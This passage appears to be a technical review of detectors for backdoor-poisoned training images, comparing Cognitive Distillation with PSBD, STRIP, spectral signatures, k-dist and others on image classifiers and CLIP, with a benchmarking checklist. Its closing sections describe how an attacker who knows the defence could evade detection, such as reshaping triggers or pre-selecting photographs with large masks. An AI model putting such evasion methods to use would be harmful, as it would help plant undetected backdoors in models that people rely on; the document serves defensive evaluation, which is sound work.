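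On the model where CD-L reached only 74.10%, STRIP reached 98.65% and SS reached 99.58%. A second detector could therefore catch backdoor images that CD misses. But a defender doesn't know which images are actually backdoored, so it is hard to tell when to trust each detector.

### AUPRC and false alarms

On ResNet-18 with WaNet, CD-L had an AUROC of 95.71% but an AUPRC of only 37.00%. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged images that carry the trigger) against recall (another name for the TPR) as the threshold varies. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 100%, and a random one has an AUPRC equal to the share of backdoor images, which is 5% in this benchmark.

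The two measures differ because clean images outnumber backdoor images by 19 to 1. The CIFAR-10 training set has 2,500 backdoor images and 47,500 clean ones. Suppose 2,000 of the clean images have smaller masks than any backdoor image, and the other 45,500 have larger masks than all of them. A random backdoor image then ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one with probability 45,500 / 47,500, so the AUROC is 95.8%.

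However, the first 2,000 images on the defender's list are all clean. By the time the list reaches the $k$-th backdoor image, it contains $2{,}000 + k$ images, of which $k$ carry the trigger. Averaging the precision over all backdoor images gives

$$\frac{1}{2{,}500}\sum_{k=1}^{2{,}500}\frac{k}{2{,}000+k} \approx 0.35,$$

so the AUPRC is about 35%. The clean images at the top make up only 4.2% of all clean images, which barely affects the AUROC, but there are almost as many of them as there are backdoor images.

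A different ranking can have the same AUROC and a far better AUPRC. If 105 of the 2,500 backdoor images have larger masks than every clean image, and the other 2,395 have smaller masks than every clean image, the AUROC is again 95.8%, but the AUPRC is about 96%. A defender could remove those 2,395 images without losing any clean ones, although the remaining 105 might be enough to keep the backdoor working.

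CD-L's result for WaNet on ResNet-18 is much closer to the ranking with 2,000 clean images at the top. Its AUROC can be that high and its AUPRC that low only if many clean images have very small masks. AC had a lower AUROC on the same model (91.41%), but its AUPRC was 76.57%, about twice that of CD-L, so a defender who wanted to discard as few clean images as possible would do better with AC in this case.

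For BadNets on traffic signs, CD-L also had a much lower AUPRC (44.90%) than AUROC (97.35%) on ResNet-18. Across all 64 models, its AUPRC on the training images averaged 76.78% and was below 50% for 12 models. AUPRC also varied more between networks than AUROC did. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 91.0% for ResNet-18 and 52.3% for PreActResNet-101.

On average, CD-L still did better than the baselines for which Huang and colleagues give an AUPRC:

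| Detector | Average AUPRC, training images | Average AUPRC, test images |
|---|---|---|
| CD-L | 76.78% | 71.69% |
| CD-F | 61.6% | 59.38% |
| AC | 51.96% | 38.2% |
| ABL | 36.35% | – |
| STRIP | 32.88% | 28.44% |
| SS | 25.52% | 10.4% |

CD-L's lead over the baselines is larger in AUPRC than in AUROC. STRIP in particular looks worse, since its AUPRC is below 40% in many cases where its AUROC is between 75% and 95%. On the training images, however, ABL had a higher average AUPRC than CD-L for SIG (79.0% against 71.9%), as did AC for BadNets on traffic signs (94.1% against 82.6%). For DFST, CD-L's 47.3% was slightly below both ABL's 49.2% and AC's 48.1%.

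Both measures summarise the whole ranking, so they don't give the TPR and FPR at the one threshold a defender actually chooses.

### Poisoning rates from 1% to 10%

Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison at poisoning rates of 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%. CD's AUROC stayed high at every rate, with a slight drop for Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet above 5%. Frequency analysis was also fairly stable, as expected, since it doesn't use the backdoored model. STRIP's results varied somewhat more, and ABL, AC and SS were quite sensitive to the rate.

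For SS, the mathematics suggests a reason. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the poisoned images in a class from the clean ones if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the clean and the poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ is a limit on how much the features vary within each group, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, which has to be below one half. The fewer poisoned images there are, the further apart the two groups must be. If an attacker adds 2,500 images to a class of 5,000, $\varepsilon$ is one third and the squared distance must be at least $18\sigma^2$. With 500 added images, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.09 and the requirement rises to $66\sigma^2$. The condition guarantees success but isn't strictly necessary, so SS may still work when the groups are closer together.

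The four attacks for which CD got slightly worse at high poisoning rates all use full-image triggers. With more poisoned images, a model may rely on more of the trigger, which would make the masks larger. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation. The drop probably matters little in practice, because such rates are easy to notice in a balanced dataset. At 10%, an attacker who relabels images from other classes adds up to 5,000 images to a class of 5,000, and a defender could spot the oversized class by counting labels.

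Low poisoning rates are more realistic, and at these rates detection can be much worse even if the AUROC is stable. Suppose that 4.2% of the clean images rank above all the backdoor images, as in the example with 2,000 clean images at the top. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 2,080 clean images would rank above the 500 backdoor images. The AUROC would still be 95.8%, but the AUPRC would fall from 35% to about 10%. Most attacks in the benchmark still worked at least 90% of the time at this rate, so the defender would face a similar threat with many more false alarms for each backdoor image found.

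### What 5% means in each dataset

The poisoning rate is a share of the whole training set, but AC and SS examine one class at a time, so a 5% rate is much more extreme in some datasets than in others.

On CIFAR-10, 2,500 poisoned images make up about a third of the images that carry the target label. On the ImageNet subset, a class has 500 training images on average. If all 5,000 poisoned images carry the same target label, they outnumber the clean images in that class by ten to one, and a defender who counted labels would find that class about eleven times as large as the others.

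CD-L achieved its nearly perfect results on the ImageNet subset against an attack that gave the model thousands of examples from which to learn the trigger. An attacker who wanted to remain unnoticed would use far fewer, and CD might do worse if the model then relied less on the trigger.

The heavy poisoning also conflicts with the assumptions behind two baselines. AC normally treats the smaller of two groups as poisoned, on the assumption that the attacker can't poison more than half of the data. Tran and colleagues' proof requires that less than half of the class be poisoned. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 included attacks with 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set.

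These assumptions cause even more trouble on test images, which have no trusted labels. Huang and colleagues gave AC and SS the model's predictions instead of labels, so a successful trigger moves an image into the target class. For BadNets on the ImageNet subset, SS fell from 99.73% on the training images to 9.20% on the test images, nearly reversing the ranking. If most images in the predicted class are backdoored, the few genuine members can look like the outliers.

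### Training without augmentation

Huang and colleagues switched off data augmentation, which typically flips and shifts the training images and so moves the trigger. A patch that is always in the same corner is easier to learn than one that moves around, so the models in this benchmark probably depend on their triggers more strongly than models trained in the usual way. This should favour detectors that measure the model's response to the trigger, including CD and STRIP. It does not help frequency analysis as much, so it may have increased CD's lead over the best baseline.

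The models were also less accurate than they could have been. Clean accuracy ranged from about 84% (MobileNetV2) to 93% (GoogLeNet) on CIFAR-10, and from 57% to 66% on the ImageNet subset. Tran and colleagues reached 92% to 93% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. Low accuracy could make CD less effective on test images if misclassified clean images have small masks, as Carter and colleagues' results suggest.

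These two effects work in opposite directions, and the benchmark can't show which is larger. Accuracy has no clear link to detection across the five networks, though. GoogLeNet was the most accurate on CIFAR-10, but CD-L did better on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. For a defender who trains with augmentation, the figures for fixed-position patches are the most likely to be too optimistic.

### The strengthened warp

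The strengthened WaNet trigger uses a control grid of 32 by 32 points, or about one per pixel on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels can therefore move in different directions, making the distortion closer to fine noise than to the smooth bend Nguyen and Tran designed.

This probably makes the attack easier for every method to detect, especially frequency analysis, because irregular shifts between neighbouring pixels leave traces in the image's high-frequency patterns. Frequency analysis had the best AUROC on WaNet, at 96.31%, compared with 95.69% for CD-L. The change is therefore unlikely to have favoured CD over frequency analysis, but both methods may score lower on the original warp.

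Huang and colleagues made a similar simplification for Dynamic. They used its trigger generator but trained the models without the original attack's changes to the training objective. That fits their threat model, but the results don't cover an attacker who also controls training.

### Baselines without the information they need

CD needs neither the target label nor clean training images, but several baselines were designed for a defender who knows more.

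Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results of SS to its need for the backdoor label. The original method doesn't strictly require it. It gives image $x_i$ the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the image's deep features, $\hat{R}$ is the average for its class, and $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most. The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and trains a new model. This works without a known target label if there are few poisoned images. With a limit of 250, the defender removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. With 2,500, it would be 3,750 from each class, or 37,500 in total, and only a quarter of the training set would remain. At the benchmark's poisoning rate, SS is therefore hardly usable unless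 the defender knows which class to clean.

The AUROC also requires a single ranking of all the images, while Tran and colleagues only compare images within a class. If one clean class varies more than the others, its images can get high scores and rank above the backdoored images. The single direction $v$ may also not be enough. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that this direction sometimes failed to separate poisoned examples, and used ten directions instead. That result is for models that process program code, but it suggests that using more directions could also improve the benchmark's version of SS.

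SS can fail even when the poisoned class is known. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) ran it on only that class, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of classes, SS found none of the poisoned images, apparently because their features were too similar to those of genuine images in the target class.

For AC, the missing target label probably matters more. In the original experiments, the method separated poisoned from legitimate images more than 99% of the time, and the defender could then discard the smaller group in a suspicious class. Huang and colleagues instead used the silhouette scores to rank images. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that AC was relatively good at removing poisoned images when the target class was known, but that its silhouette test missed more than half of the attacks.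 The test also depends heavily on the dataset and the network. Catching 75% of the attacks required a threshold of 0.15 or lower, and models trained on clean handwritten digits had silhouette scores of up to 0.11, so the margin between them is small.

STRIP was designed to blend a suspicious image with images from a small clean set. To test it on training sets, Huang and colleagues instead blended with the suspect training data, 5% of which carried the trigger. They report that this made no dramatic difference. The change is also unlikely to explain STRIP's AUROC of 57.26% on the traffic sign dataset GTSRB, because STRIP reached 97.89% on CIFAR-10 for the same type of attack. Gao and colleagues had reported no missed triggers or false alarms on GTSRB. Such different results on the same dataset suggest that STRIP depends on details of the patch or the training that AUROC and error rates don't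 measure.

According to *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, the frequency analysis detector was a PyTorch reproduction trained on GTSRB. It was therefore trained on traffic signs but used to detect triggers in photographs of animals and vehicles, and a detector trained on CIFAR-10 might have done better. But it also had an advantage over CD, because its training included a wide range of artificial triggers, while CD had no information about what triggers look like.

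The choice of settings probably favoured CD too. Huang and colleagues used the original settings for AC, SS and STRIP but chose $\alpha$ for CD themselves, with a different value for the ImageNet subset. The advantage is probably small, at least on CIFAR-10, where CD's average results were stable across a tenfold range of $\alpha$.

The comparison is fair for a defender who has no clean training images and does not know the target class, and CD-L is the best of the tested methods in that situation. A defender who knows the target class should expect a smaller difference between the methods, particularly between CD and AC.

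## How the method fares in later comparisons

In the original benchmark, CD-L had an average AUROC of about 95% on test images and 96% on training images. Researchers have since used CD as a baseline for newer detectors. In some of their tests, CD-L still found nearly all the backdoor images, but in others it flagged backdoor images less often than clean ones.

### PSBD removes parts of the network

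CD replaces parts of the image and checks whether the output stays the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar detector, Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection (*PSBD*), that alters the network instead of the image. It uses dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero. Developers normally use dropout during training, but PSBD applies it only afterwards, when the model classifies the images the defender wants to check.

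With the right amount of dropout, a backdoored model changes its prediction for most clean images but sticks to the target label for backdoor images. PSBD measures this with the prediction shift uncertainty (PSU):

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x)=P_c(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

Here $c$ is the class the model predicts without dropout, $P_c(x)$ is the probability it gives that class, and $P_c^{(i)}(x)$ is the probability in the $i$-th of $k$ runs with dropout. Suppose a model gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 for a clean picture of a ship, and 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15 in three runs with dropout. The mean of the three runs is 0.15, so the PSU is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. If the probability for a backdoor image goes from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.95 and 0.99, the PSU is only 0.02, and a value this low suggests that the image is backdoored.

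The defender has to choose the dropout rate without knowing which images carry the trigger. Li and colleagues do this with a set of unlabeled clean images 5% as large as the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). They look for a rate that changes about 80% of the predictions for these images and at which the training set differs from them the most. PSBD then flags every training image whose PSU is below the 25th percentile of the clean set.

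Li and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from "neuron bias", in which training makes some paths through the network favour particular classes. The model then relies on these paths when dropout removes the features it would otherwise use to classify an image. On CIFAR-10, almost all the clean images that changed class moved to the target class, which fits this explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, most such images moved to a class other than the target, but PSBD still worked.

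PSBD also requires less computation than CD. It uses 28 forward passes per image, three at each of the nine dropout rates it tries and one without dropout, while CD uses the equivalent of about 200.

### CD-L's results in the PSBD tests

Li and colleagues ran CD-L on the same models as PSBD, all ResNet-18. The table shows CD-L's TPR and FPR in per cent. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs (GTSRB) and 2% on Tiny ImageNet.

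| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8 / 15.8 | 91.1 / 19.3 | 46.2 / 17.6 |
| Blend | 97.6 / 15.6 | 46.2 / 19.9 | 87.4 / 17.5 |
| Trojan | 99.9 / 16.1 | 96.7 / 19.4 | 98.5 / 15.0 |
| Label-Consistent (clean-label) | 96.2 / 15.9 | 41.6 / 17.5 | 93.1 / 20.3 |
| WaNet | 86.3 / 14.4 | 3.1 / 18.2 | 57.7 / 15.1 |
| ISSBA | 96.5 / 15.7 | 70.5 / 19.7 | 97.8 / 13.7 |
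| Adaptive-Blend | 43.2 / 16.7 | 2.8 / 15.8 | 33.1 / 17.6 |
| CD-L average | 88.5 / 15.7 | 50.3 / 18.5 | 73.4 / 16.7 |
| PSBD average | 99.4 / 13.6 | 95.5 / 19.2 | 92.9 / 12.1 |

(Li and colleagues print an average TPR of 85.5% for CD-L on CIFAR-10, but their seven results average 88.5%.)

PSBD found clearly more of the backdoor images than CD-L on every dataset. The two methods had similar false positive rates, so the difference in true positive rate (TPR) isn't just due to a stricter threshold for CD-L. When Li and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 5% for the six attacks other than Adaptive-Blend, CD-L's average TPR fell to 82.8% on CIFAR-10, 30.3% on the traffic signs and 58.6% on Tiny ImageNet, while PSBD's stayed above 93% on all three.

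CD-L did worst on the traffic signs, where it flagged 3.1% of the WaNet images and 18.2% of the clean ones. Picking images at random would have found more of the WaNet images for the same number of false alarms. Many backdoor images must have had larger masks than the clean images that CD-L flagged, although the method assumes that backdoor images have smaller masks.

On Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues also report an average AUROC of 0.737 for CD-L and 0.967 for PSBD. At least one of the figures behind CD-L's average, the 0.548 for the clean-label attack, can't be right for the models in the table. CD-L catches 93.1% of that attack's backdoor images at an FPR of 20.3%. Since the TPR never falls as a defender loosens the threshold, the AUROC must be at least 0.931 × (1 − 0.203), or 0.74. The results at a poisoning rate of 5% don't fit the 0.548 either. This one error is too small to explain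 PSBD's lead, but 0.737 is probably too low.

The clean-label results have another problem. Each class in Tiny ImageNet has 500 images, or 0.5% of the training set, so an attack that alters only images of the target class can't reach a poisoning rate of 10%. Either the real rate was much lower, or the attack also poisoned and relabeled images from other classes and so wasn't clean-label.

### Why CD-L did worse than in its own benchmark

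Part of the difference may come from the choice of threshold, which affects the TPR but not the AUROC. CD-L's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was always close to 16%, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than one standard deviation below the mean, so Li and colleagues probably set the threshold there for every attack.

But the threshold doesn't explain everything. At a poisoning rate of 5%, CD-L detected 43.0% of the WaNet images on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 14.9%. The AUROC would be highest if CD-L ranked these images above every clean image and the other WaNet images just below the threshold. Even then, the AUROC would be 0.430 × 0.149 + 0.851, or 91.5%, compared with 95.71% in the original benchmark for the same dataset, network and poisoning rate.

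Li and colleagues also used a different version of the attack. They trained with "cover" images, which carry a trigger but keep their correct label, and for WaNet they used two of these for every poisoned image. This is closer to Nguyen and Tran's design than the attack in the original benchmark, which strengthened the warp and used no cover images. With cover images in training, the model can't use just any sign of warping to predict the target label, so it has to respond to something more specific. CD may then need to keep more of the image to preserve the model's output.

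Adaptive-Blend uses the same strategy with a blended picture and one cover image per poisoned image. It aims to defeat detectors that rely on a gap between the features of clean and backdoor images. Images with the trigger appear under both correct and wrong labels, which makes the network less likely to put all of them in a separate group. CD-L doesn't rely on such a gap, but its TPR on CIFAR-10 was only 43.2% against Adaptive-Blend, compared with 97.6% against the ordinary Blend attack.

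These two attacks differ in more than the use of cover images. The Adaptive-Blend models had a tenth or a fifth as many poisoned images, and Li and colleagues trained them with data augmentation, which they did not use for the other attacks on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The result shows that CD-L can miss most of the backdoor images in an attack that works 87% of the time, but it doesn't show which of the three differences is responsible.

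On Tiny ImageNet, CD-L detected fewer than half of the images with a BadNets patch, although the attack worked almost every time. Such a patch should be the easiest case for CD, and CD-L had an AUROC of 100% against it on an ImageNet subset with larger photographs. A poorly chosen $\alpha$ could explain the difference, because Li and colleagues followed the published settings for CD-L, which were for CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset, and none of these has images of 64 by 64 pixels. Data augmentation, which they used for all the Tiny ImageNet models, could also explain it. A few runs with different values of $\alpha$ would have helped to separate the two explanations.

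### The incentive to leave baselines weak

Researchers who propose a detector have good reason to adjust it until it works, but little reason to do the same for competing detectors. This doesn't require dishonesty, because they know their own method best and running a baseline with its default settings is normal and defensible.

In the same tests on traffic signs, spectral signatures had a TPR of 47.6% and an FPR of 50.2% against each of six quite different attacks. The method flagged about half of all the images every time. These figures reflect a setting that doesn't suit the poisoning rate, so they are very weak evidence of how well spectral signatures can work.

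CD-L's results vary with the attack, so it was at least responding to the images. But the conditions favoured PSBD. Li and colleagues found that data augmentation made PSBD much better on Tiny ImageNet, and they recommend augmentation whenever a model generalises poorly. They also gave PSBD a set of clean images, which CD doesn't need to rank a training set. The comparison is still relevant to defenders who have clean images, but it doesn't show which method makes better use of the same information.

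The original benchmark's settings probably favoured CD instead, so its performance for a typical defender may fall between the two sets of results.

### Backdoors in models trained on captions

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains an image encoder and a text encoder on pairs of images and captions. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, the model compares it with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. Nobody has to label the images, so developers can use millions of pairs from the web.

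*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors can find poisoned image-text pairs in training data. Its baselines included CD and Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). All four of the CD paper's authors took part, as did Yige Li, who had led the work on ABL, so unusually, the team had no obvious interest in making the older methods look bad.

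The training data was about 2.3 million pairs from the CC3M dataset, and the target label was "banana". With a patch as the trigger and ResNet-50 as the image encoder, poisoning 0.01% of the pairs (around 230) was enough for an attack success rate of 100%. Most other triggers needed 0.1%.

The table compares CD with k-dist, a simple outlier detector, on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The detection figures are AUROCs in per cent.

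| Attack | CD, ResNet-50 | k-dist, ResNet-50 | CD, ViT | k-dist, ViT | ASR, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.17 | 99.75 | 8.40 | 98.48 | 99.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 48.68 | 96.75 | 50.30 | 69.22 | 19.0% |
| Nashville | 98.33 | 99.51 | 95.36 | 99.06 | 41.4% |
| WaNet | 99.19 | 99.82 | 45.69 | 98.45 | 12.2% |
| Blend | 99.64 | 99.82 | 96.36 | 99.68 | 95.8% |
| SIG | 99.06 | 99.67 | 80.05 | 99.33 | 82.9% |

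The abstract's claim that existing detectors fail on CLIP is fair for ABL, which never got above 66% on CC3M, but too harsh for CD with ResNet-50. In the full comparison, CD had an AUROC above 95% for nine of the ten attacks and failed only on the clean-label one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the captions are the reason. In the other backdoor attacks, every poisoned image has a caption built from a fixed template, so the model learns one strong link, whereas the clean-label attack uses ordinary sentences that happen to mention a banana.

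However, CD's good results depend on reversing its usual score. In CLIP, backdoor images had larger masks than clean ones, so the researchers treated a high mask norm as suspicious. With the usual score, CD's AUROC for the patch on ResNet-50 would have been 2.83% instead of 97.17%.

On the vision transformer, the reversed score gave 8.40% for the same kind of patch, so the usual score would have given 91.60%. The backdoor images had large masks on one network and small masks on the other. A defender doesn't know which images carry the trigger, and so can't check whether to reverse the score. For a model trained with captions, images with unusually large or small mask norms may be worth checking, but flagging both extremes would also add false alarms.

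### Why outlier detection works at such low rates

k-dist runs an image and a random batch of other image-caption pairs through the model and measures the distance from the image's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set $k$ to 16 and used batches of 2,048. The trigger is a strong signal, so the model embeds backdoor images in a region of their own, far from ordinary images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a backdoor image has an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch. Even if the batch contains two or three, the image's sixteenth nearest neighbour has to be a clean image or caption, which is far away.

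A fixed distance isn't always a fair standard, because some kinds of clean pictures are also more spread out than others. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares an image $q$ with its own neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

$NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. If the sixteenth neighbour of $q$ is 0.8 away, and each of $q$'s neighbours has its own sixteenth neighbour 0.4 away, the score is 2. A clean image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

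If this reasoning is right, detection should fail once there are enough backdoor images to be one another's neighbours. At a rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 of them, and the AUROC of SLOF fell to 63.00%. With $k$ = 256, which exceeds the number of backdoor images, the AUROC rose to 99.99%. But at a rate of 5%, a batch contains about 102 backdoor images, more than enough to supply all 16 neighbours, and SLOF still reached 99.87%. So scarcity can't be the only reason detection works, and the backdoor images probably also lie further apart from one another than clean images do.

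For the patch on ResNet-50, the small gap in AUROC between CD (97.17%) and k-dist (99.75%) makes a large difference in practice. To catch 95% of the 230 or so backdoor images, a defender would have to flag about 314,000 clean pairs (13.67%) with CD, compared with about 7,400 (0.32%) with k-dist. CD also took 11.2 hours on four graphics processors, compared with about 15 minutes for the outlier detectors, not counting the time to train the model.

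These results don't carry over to CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%, where backdoor images form a large group within their class. But they show that for a large set of captioned images, a newer method from the same researchers works better than CD.

### SCALE-UP, TeCo, IBD-PSC and TED++

Several other detectors check images one at a time while a model is in use. Most make some change and check whether the prediction stays the same.

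SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values of an image, for example by three, and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Triggers tend to survive this better than ordinary content. Its weakness is that pixel values can't go above 255. Tripling pixels of 100 and 200 sets both to 255, which removes the contrast between them and may remove part of the trigger. TeCo applies corruptions such as noise and blur, and checks how consistent the prediction is across them.

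IBD-PSC avoids the limit on pixel values by amplifying signals inside the network, at several of its normalisation layers. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *TED++* that IBD-PSC does well against many attacks but struggles with source-specific ones, in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes.

TED++ follows an image through the layers of the network. It needs a few clean, labelled images from each class and works as follows:

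1. At each layer, sort the clean images by how close their features are to those of the suspicious image.
2. Find the first one that belongs to the class the model predicted, and record its position in the list. With five clean images for each of ten classes, this rank is between 1 and 50.
3. Use the distances between nearby clean images to estimate how far the features of a class normally spread. If the suspicious image is further away than that, replace its rank with the worst possible one.
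4. Compare the sequence of ranks over all layers with the sequences for clean images, and flag the image if it doesn't fit their usual pattern.

A clean image of a horse should stay fairly close to other horses throughout. An image of a ship with a trigger for "horse" starts out near the ships and moves to the horses later. Step 3 is new compared with TED, an earlier method that could give a backdoor image a good rank just because all the other clean images were even further away.

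Of these four detectors, Li and colleagues compared only SCALE-UP with CD-L. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the two had similar average TPRs on each dataset, but SCALE-UP flagged more clean images (24.4% against 15.7% on CIFAR-10, and 33.8% against 18.5% on the traffic signs). At 5%, SCALE-UP caught more backdoor images on all three datasets but again flagged more clean ones. On CIFAR-10, for instance, it caught about 92% at an FPR of 22.5%, while CD-L caught 82.8% at 16.2%. Neither method is clearly better, because the results don't compare them at the same FPR.

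Le and colleagues tested TED++ against SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC, STRIP and TED, but not against CD. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over nine attacks was 96.65% for TED++, 88.82% for IBD-PSC, 82.96% for TED, 76.81% for SCALE-UP and 69.08% for STRIP. The SCALE-UP results in this study and the PSBD tests can't be used to conclude that TED++ beats CD by a wide margin, because a ranking based on separate experiments would mostly reflect how each group set them up. Results for STRIP against BadNets differ widely between the two studies, even though both used ResNet-18. STRIP had an AUROC of 64.08% on CIFAR-10 in Le and colleagues' tests. In the PSBD tests, it caught every BadNets image at an FPR of 11.3%, so its AUROC must have been at least 88.7%.

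### Judging the evidence

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 183 papers on backdoor defences, published from 2018 to 2025, tested their methods. More than 73% of the defences relied on CIFAR-10 or the MNIST digits, while only about 20% used the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Clean-label attacks were rare in the tests. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only about 5% reported running times.

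Abad and colleagues also re-tested about 15 defences, including SCALE-UP but not CD, in more than 3,000 experiments with default settings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average ASR after SCALE-UP rose from 48.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 84.3% at 20%. On ImageNet, many of the defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. The same uncertainty applies to CD-L on Tiny ImageNet.

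By these standards, the CLIP study is the strongest of the later tests of CD. It used millions of realistic images, two types of network, very low poisoning rates and a clean-label attack, and it reported running times. The PSBD tests repeated each experiment ten times and included Adaptive-Blend, but they covered only one network and no dataset with large images. Their clean-label results are doubtful because of the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues faced the same limit on ImageNet, where altering every image in a class still gave a lower poisoning rate than their other attacks used.

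Neither study tested an attacker who tries to make CD's masks larger. Adaptive-Blend targets a different kind of detector, so an attack aimed at CD may be more effective than CD-L's poor results against Adaptive-Blend suggest.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Some of these points come from the guidelines of Abad and colleagues, and the others address problems in the tests above.

1. Reproduce a published result for each baseline before running it on anything new. If CD-L fails on a BadNets patch, check the settings first.
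2. Run all detectors on the same trained models and the same images, and state what extra data each one receives.
3. Spend the same effort on tuning every method, or use default settings for all of them. For CD, choose $\alpha$ separately for each dataset and network by looking at a few masks.
4. Decide before the test whether high or low scores are suspicious, without using information about which images carry the trigger.
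5. Report the TPR of every detector at the same false positive rates, such as 1% and 5%, along with the AUROC and AUPRC.
6. Describe the attack in full, including cover images, changes to labels, data augmentation and the poisoned share of the target class.
7. Give the ASR for every model, and show separately how many of the missed images actually activated the backdoor.
8. Include poisoning rates of 1% or less, a true clean-label attack and a trigger that covers the whole image.
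9. Use at least one convolutional network, one vision transformer and one dataset of large photographs.
10. Train each model several times and report how much the results vary.
11. Run the detectors on a dataset without a backdoor, and measure how much accuracy a new model loses when it trains on the images that remain.
12. Measure running times on the same hardware, including the time to train any additional models.
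13. Test each detector against an attacker who knows how it works, not just against an attack that someone designed to evade a different method.

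## Testing against attackers who know the defence

All twelve attacks in CD's original benchmark are older than CD, so their designers had no reason to care about the size of a CD mask. They wanted triggers that people overlook or other detectors miss. CD's code is public, so an attacker can train a model on their own poisoned images, run CD on it, and change the trigger until the masks look normal. High detection rates against the older attacks are weak evidence that CD would detect an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Many of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed don't cover adaptive attacks.

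An attacker who knows about CD would target its assumption that the model needs only a small part of a backdoor image to output the target label. A backdoor doesn't have to work this way, because the model could in principle learn to respond only when most or all of the trigger is present. To achieve this, the attacker has to do more than make the trigger cover the whole image, since blends, filters and warps do that and still had small masks.

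### Three attempts to evade CD

Huang and colleagues tried three strategies against their own method, all on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

One way to attack CD is to make the trigger more conspicuous, so that the model might rely on more of it. One test used a larger BadNets patch, and another used a more visible version of the blended Hello Kitty picture. Both changes could reduce CD's AUROC, but the trigger had to be about as large as the main object in the picture to evade detection. The masks of clean images cover roughly the main object, so a backdoor mask has to be about that large to look normal.

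An attacker who knows the defence can also weaken the attack so that the trigger has less influence on the prediction. Huang and colleagues tested this by lowering the poisoning rate for BadNets, SIG and Nashville, and by making the Hello Kitty picture fainter. CD performed better than the other detectors at low poisoning rates, but less well when the picture was blended in at under 2% strength. At 2%, no pixel changes by more than about 5 of its 255 brightness levels. The weakened attacks evaded detection only when they also succeeded less often, and other detectors also did poorly against attacks that barely worked.

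The last strategy was to alter the training itself, which goes beyond the threat model CD was built for. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the model to spread its attention evenly over all the pixels of a backdoor image. The results depended on the trigger:

- For patches (BadNets, Trojan and the clean-label attack CL), Dynamic and Blend, CD's AUROC stayed above 0.8.
- For the style triggers (DFST, Nashville and Smooth), the masks did become larger, but the ASR fell to 40% or less. Nashville's was 15.6%, compared with 99.0% after normal training.
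- For FC, SIG and WaNet, CD could detect the backdoor images even when the ASR was low.

Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to sacrifice either success or stealth, and that even then the evasion is only partial.

### Does evasion always have a cost?

The altered BadNets model is a possible counterexample. It used the same kind of patch and still had an ASR of 100%, so the attack was no less stealthy or successful. The attacker's gain depends on how far detection fell. With normal training, CD-L's AUROC on ResNet-18 was above 99.8% for all five attacks in that group, so a result only slightly above 80% would be a steep drop.

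An AUROC of 0.8 may also be too low for blocking images. Suppose the mask norms of clean and backdoor images follow two normal distributions with the same spread. A defender who accepts a false positive rate of 5% would catch 32% of the backdoor images, or 13% at a false positive rate of 1%. To catch 90% of the backdoor images, the defender would have to flag 54% of the clean ones. Real mask norms won't follow these distributions exactly, but results this poor are possible with an AUROC of 0.8.

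A low ASR doesn't always hinder an attacker much. If an attack works 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 92% of the time. An attacker who controls training can do even better, because they can use the model to check in advance which photographs work. They could also run CD on those photographs and use only the ones with large masks.

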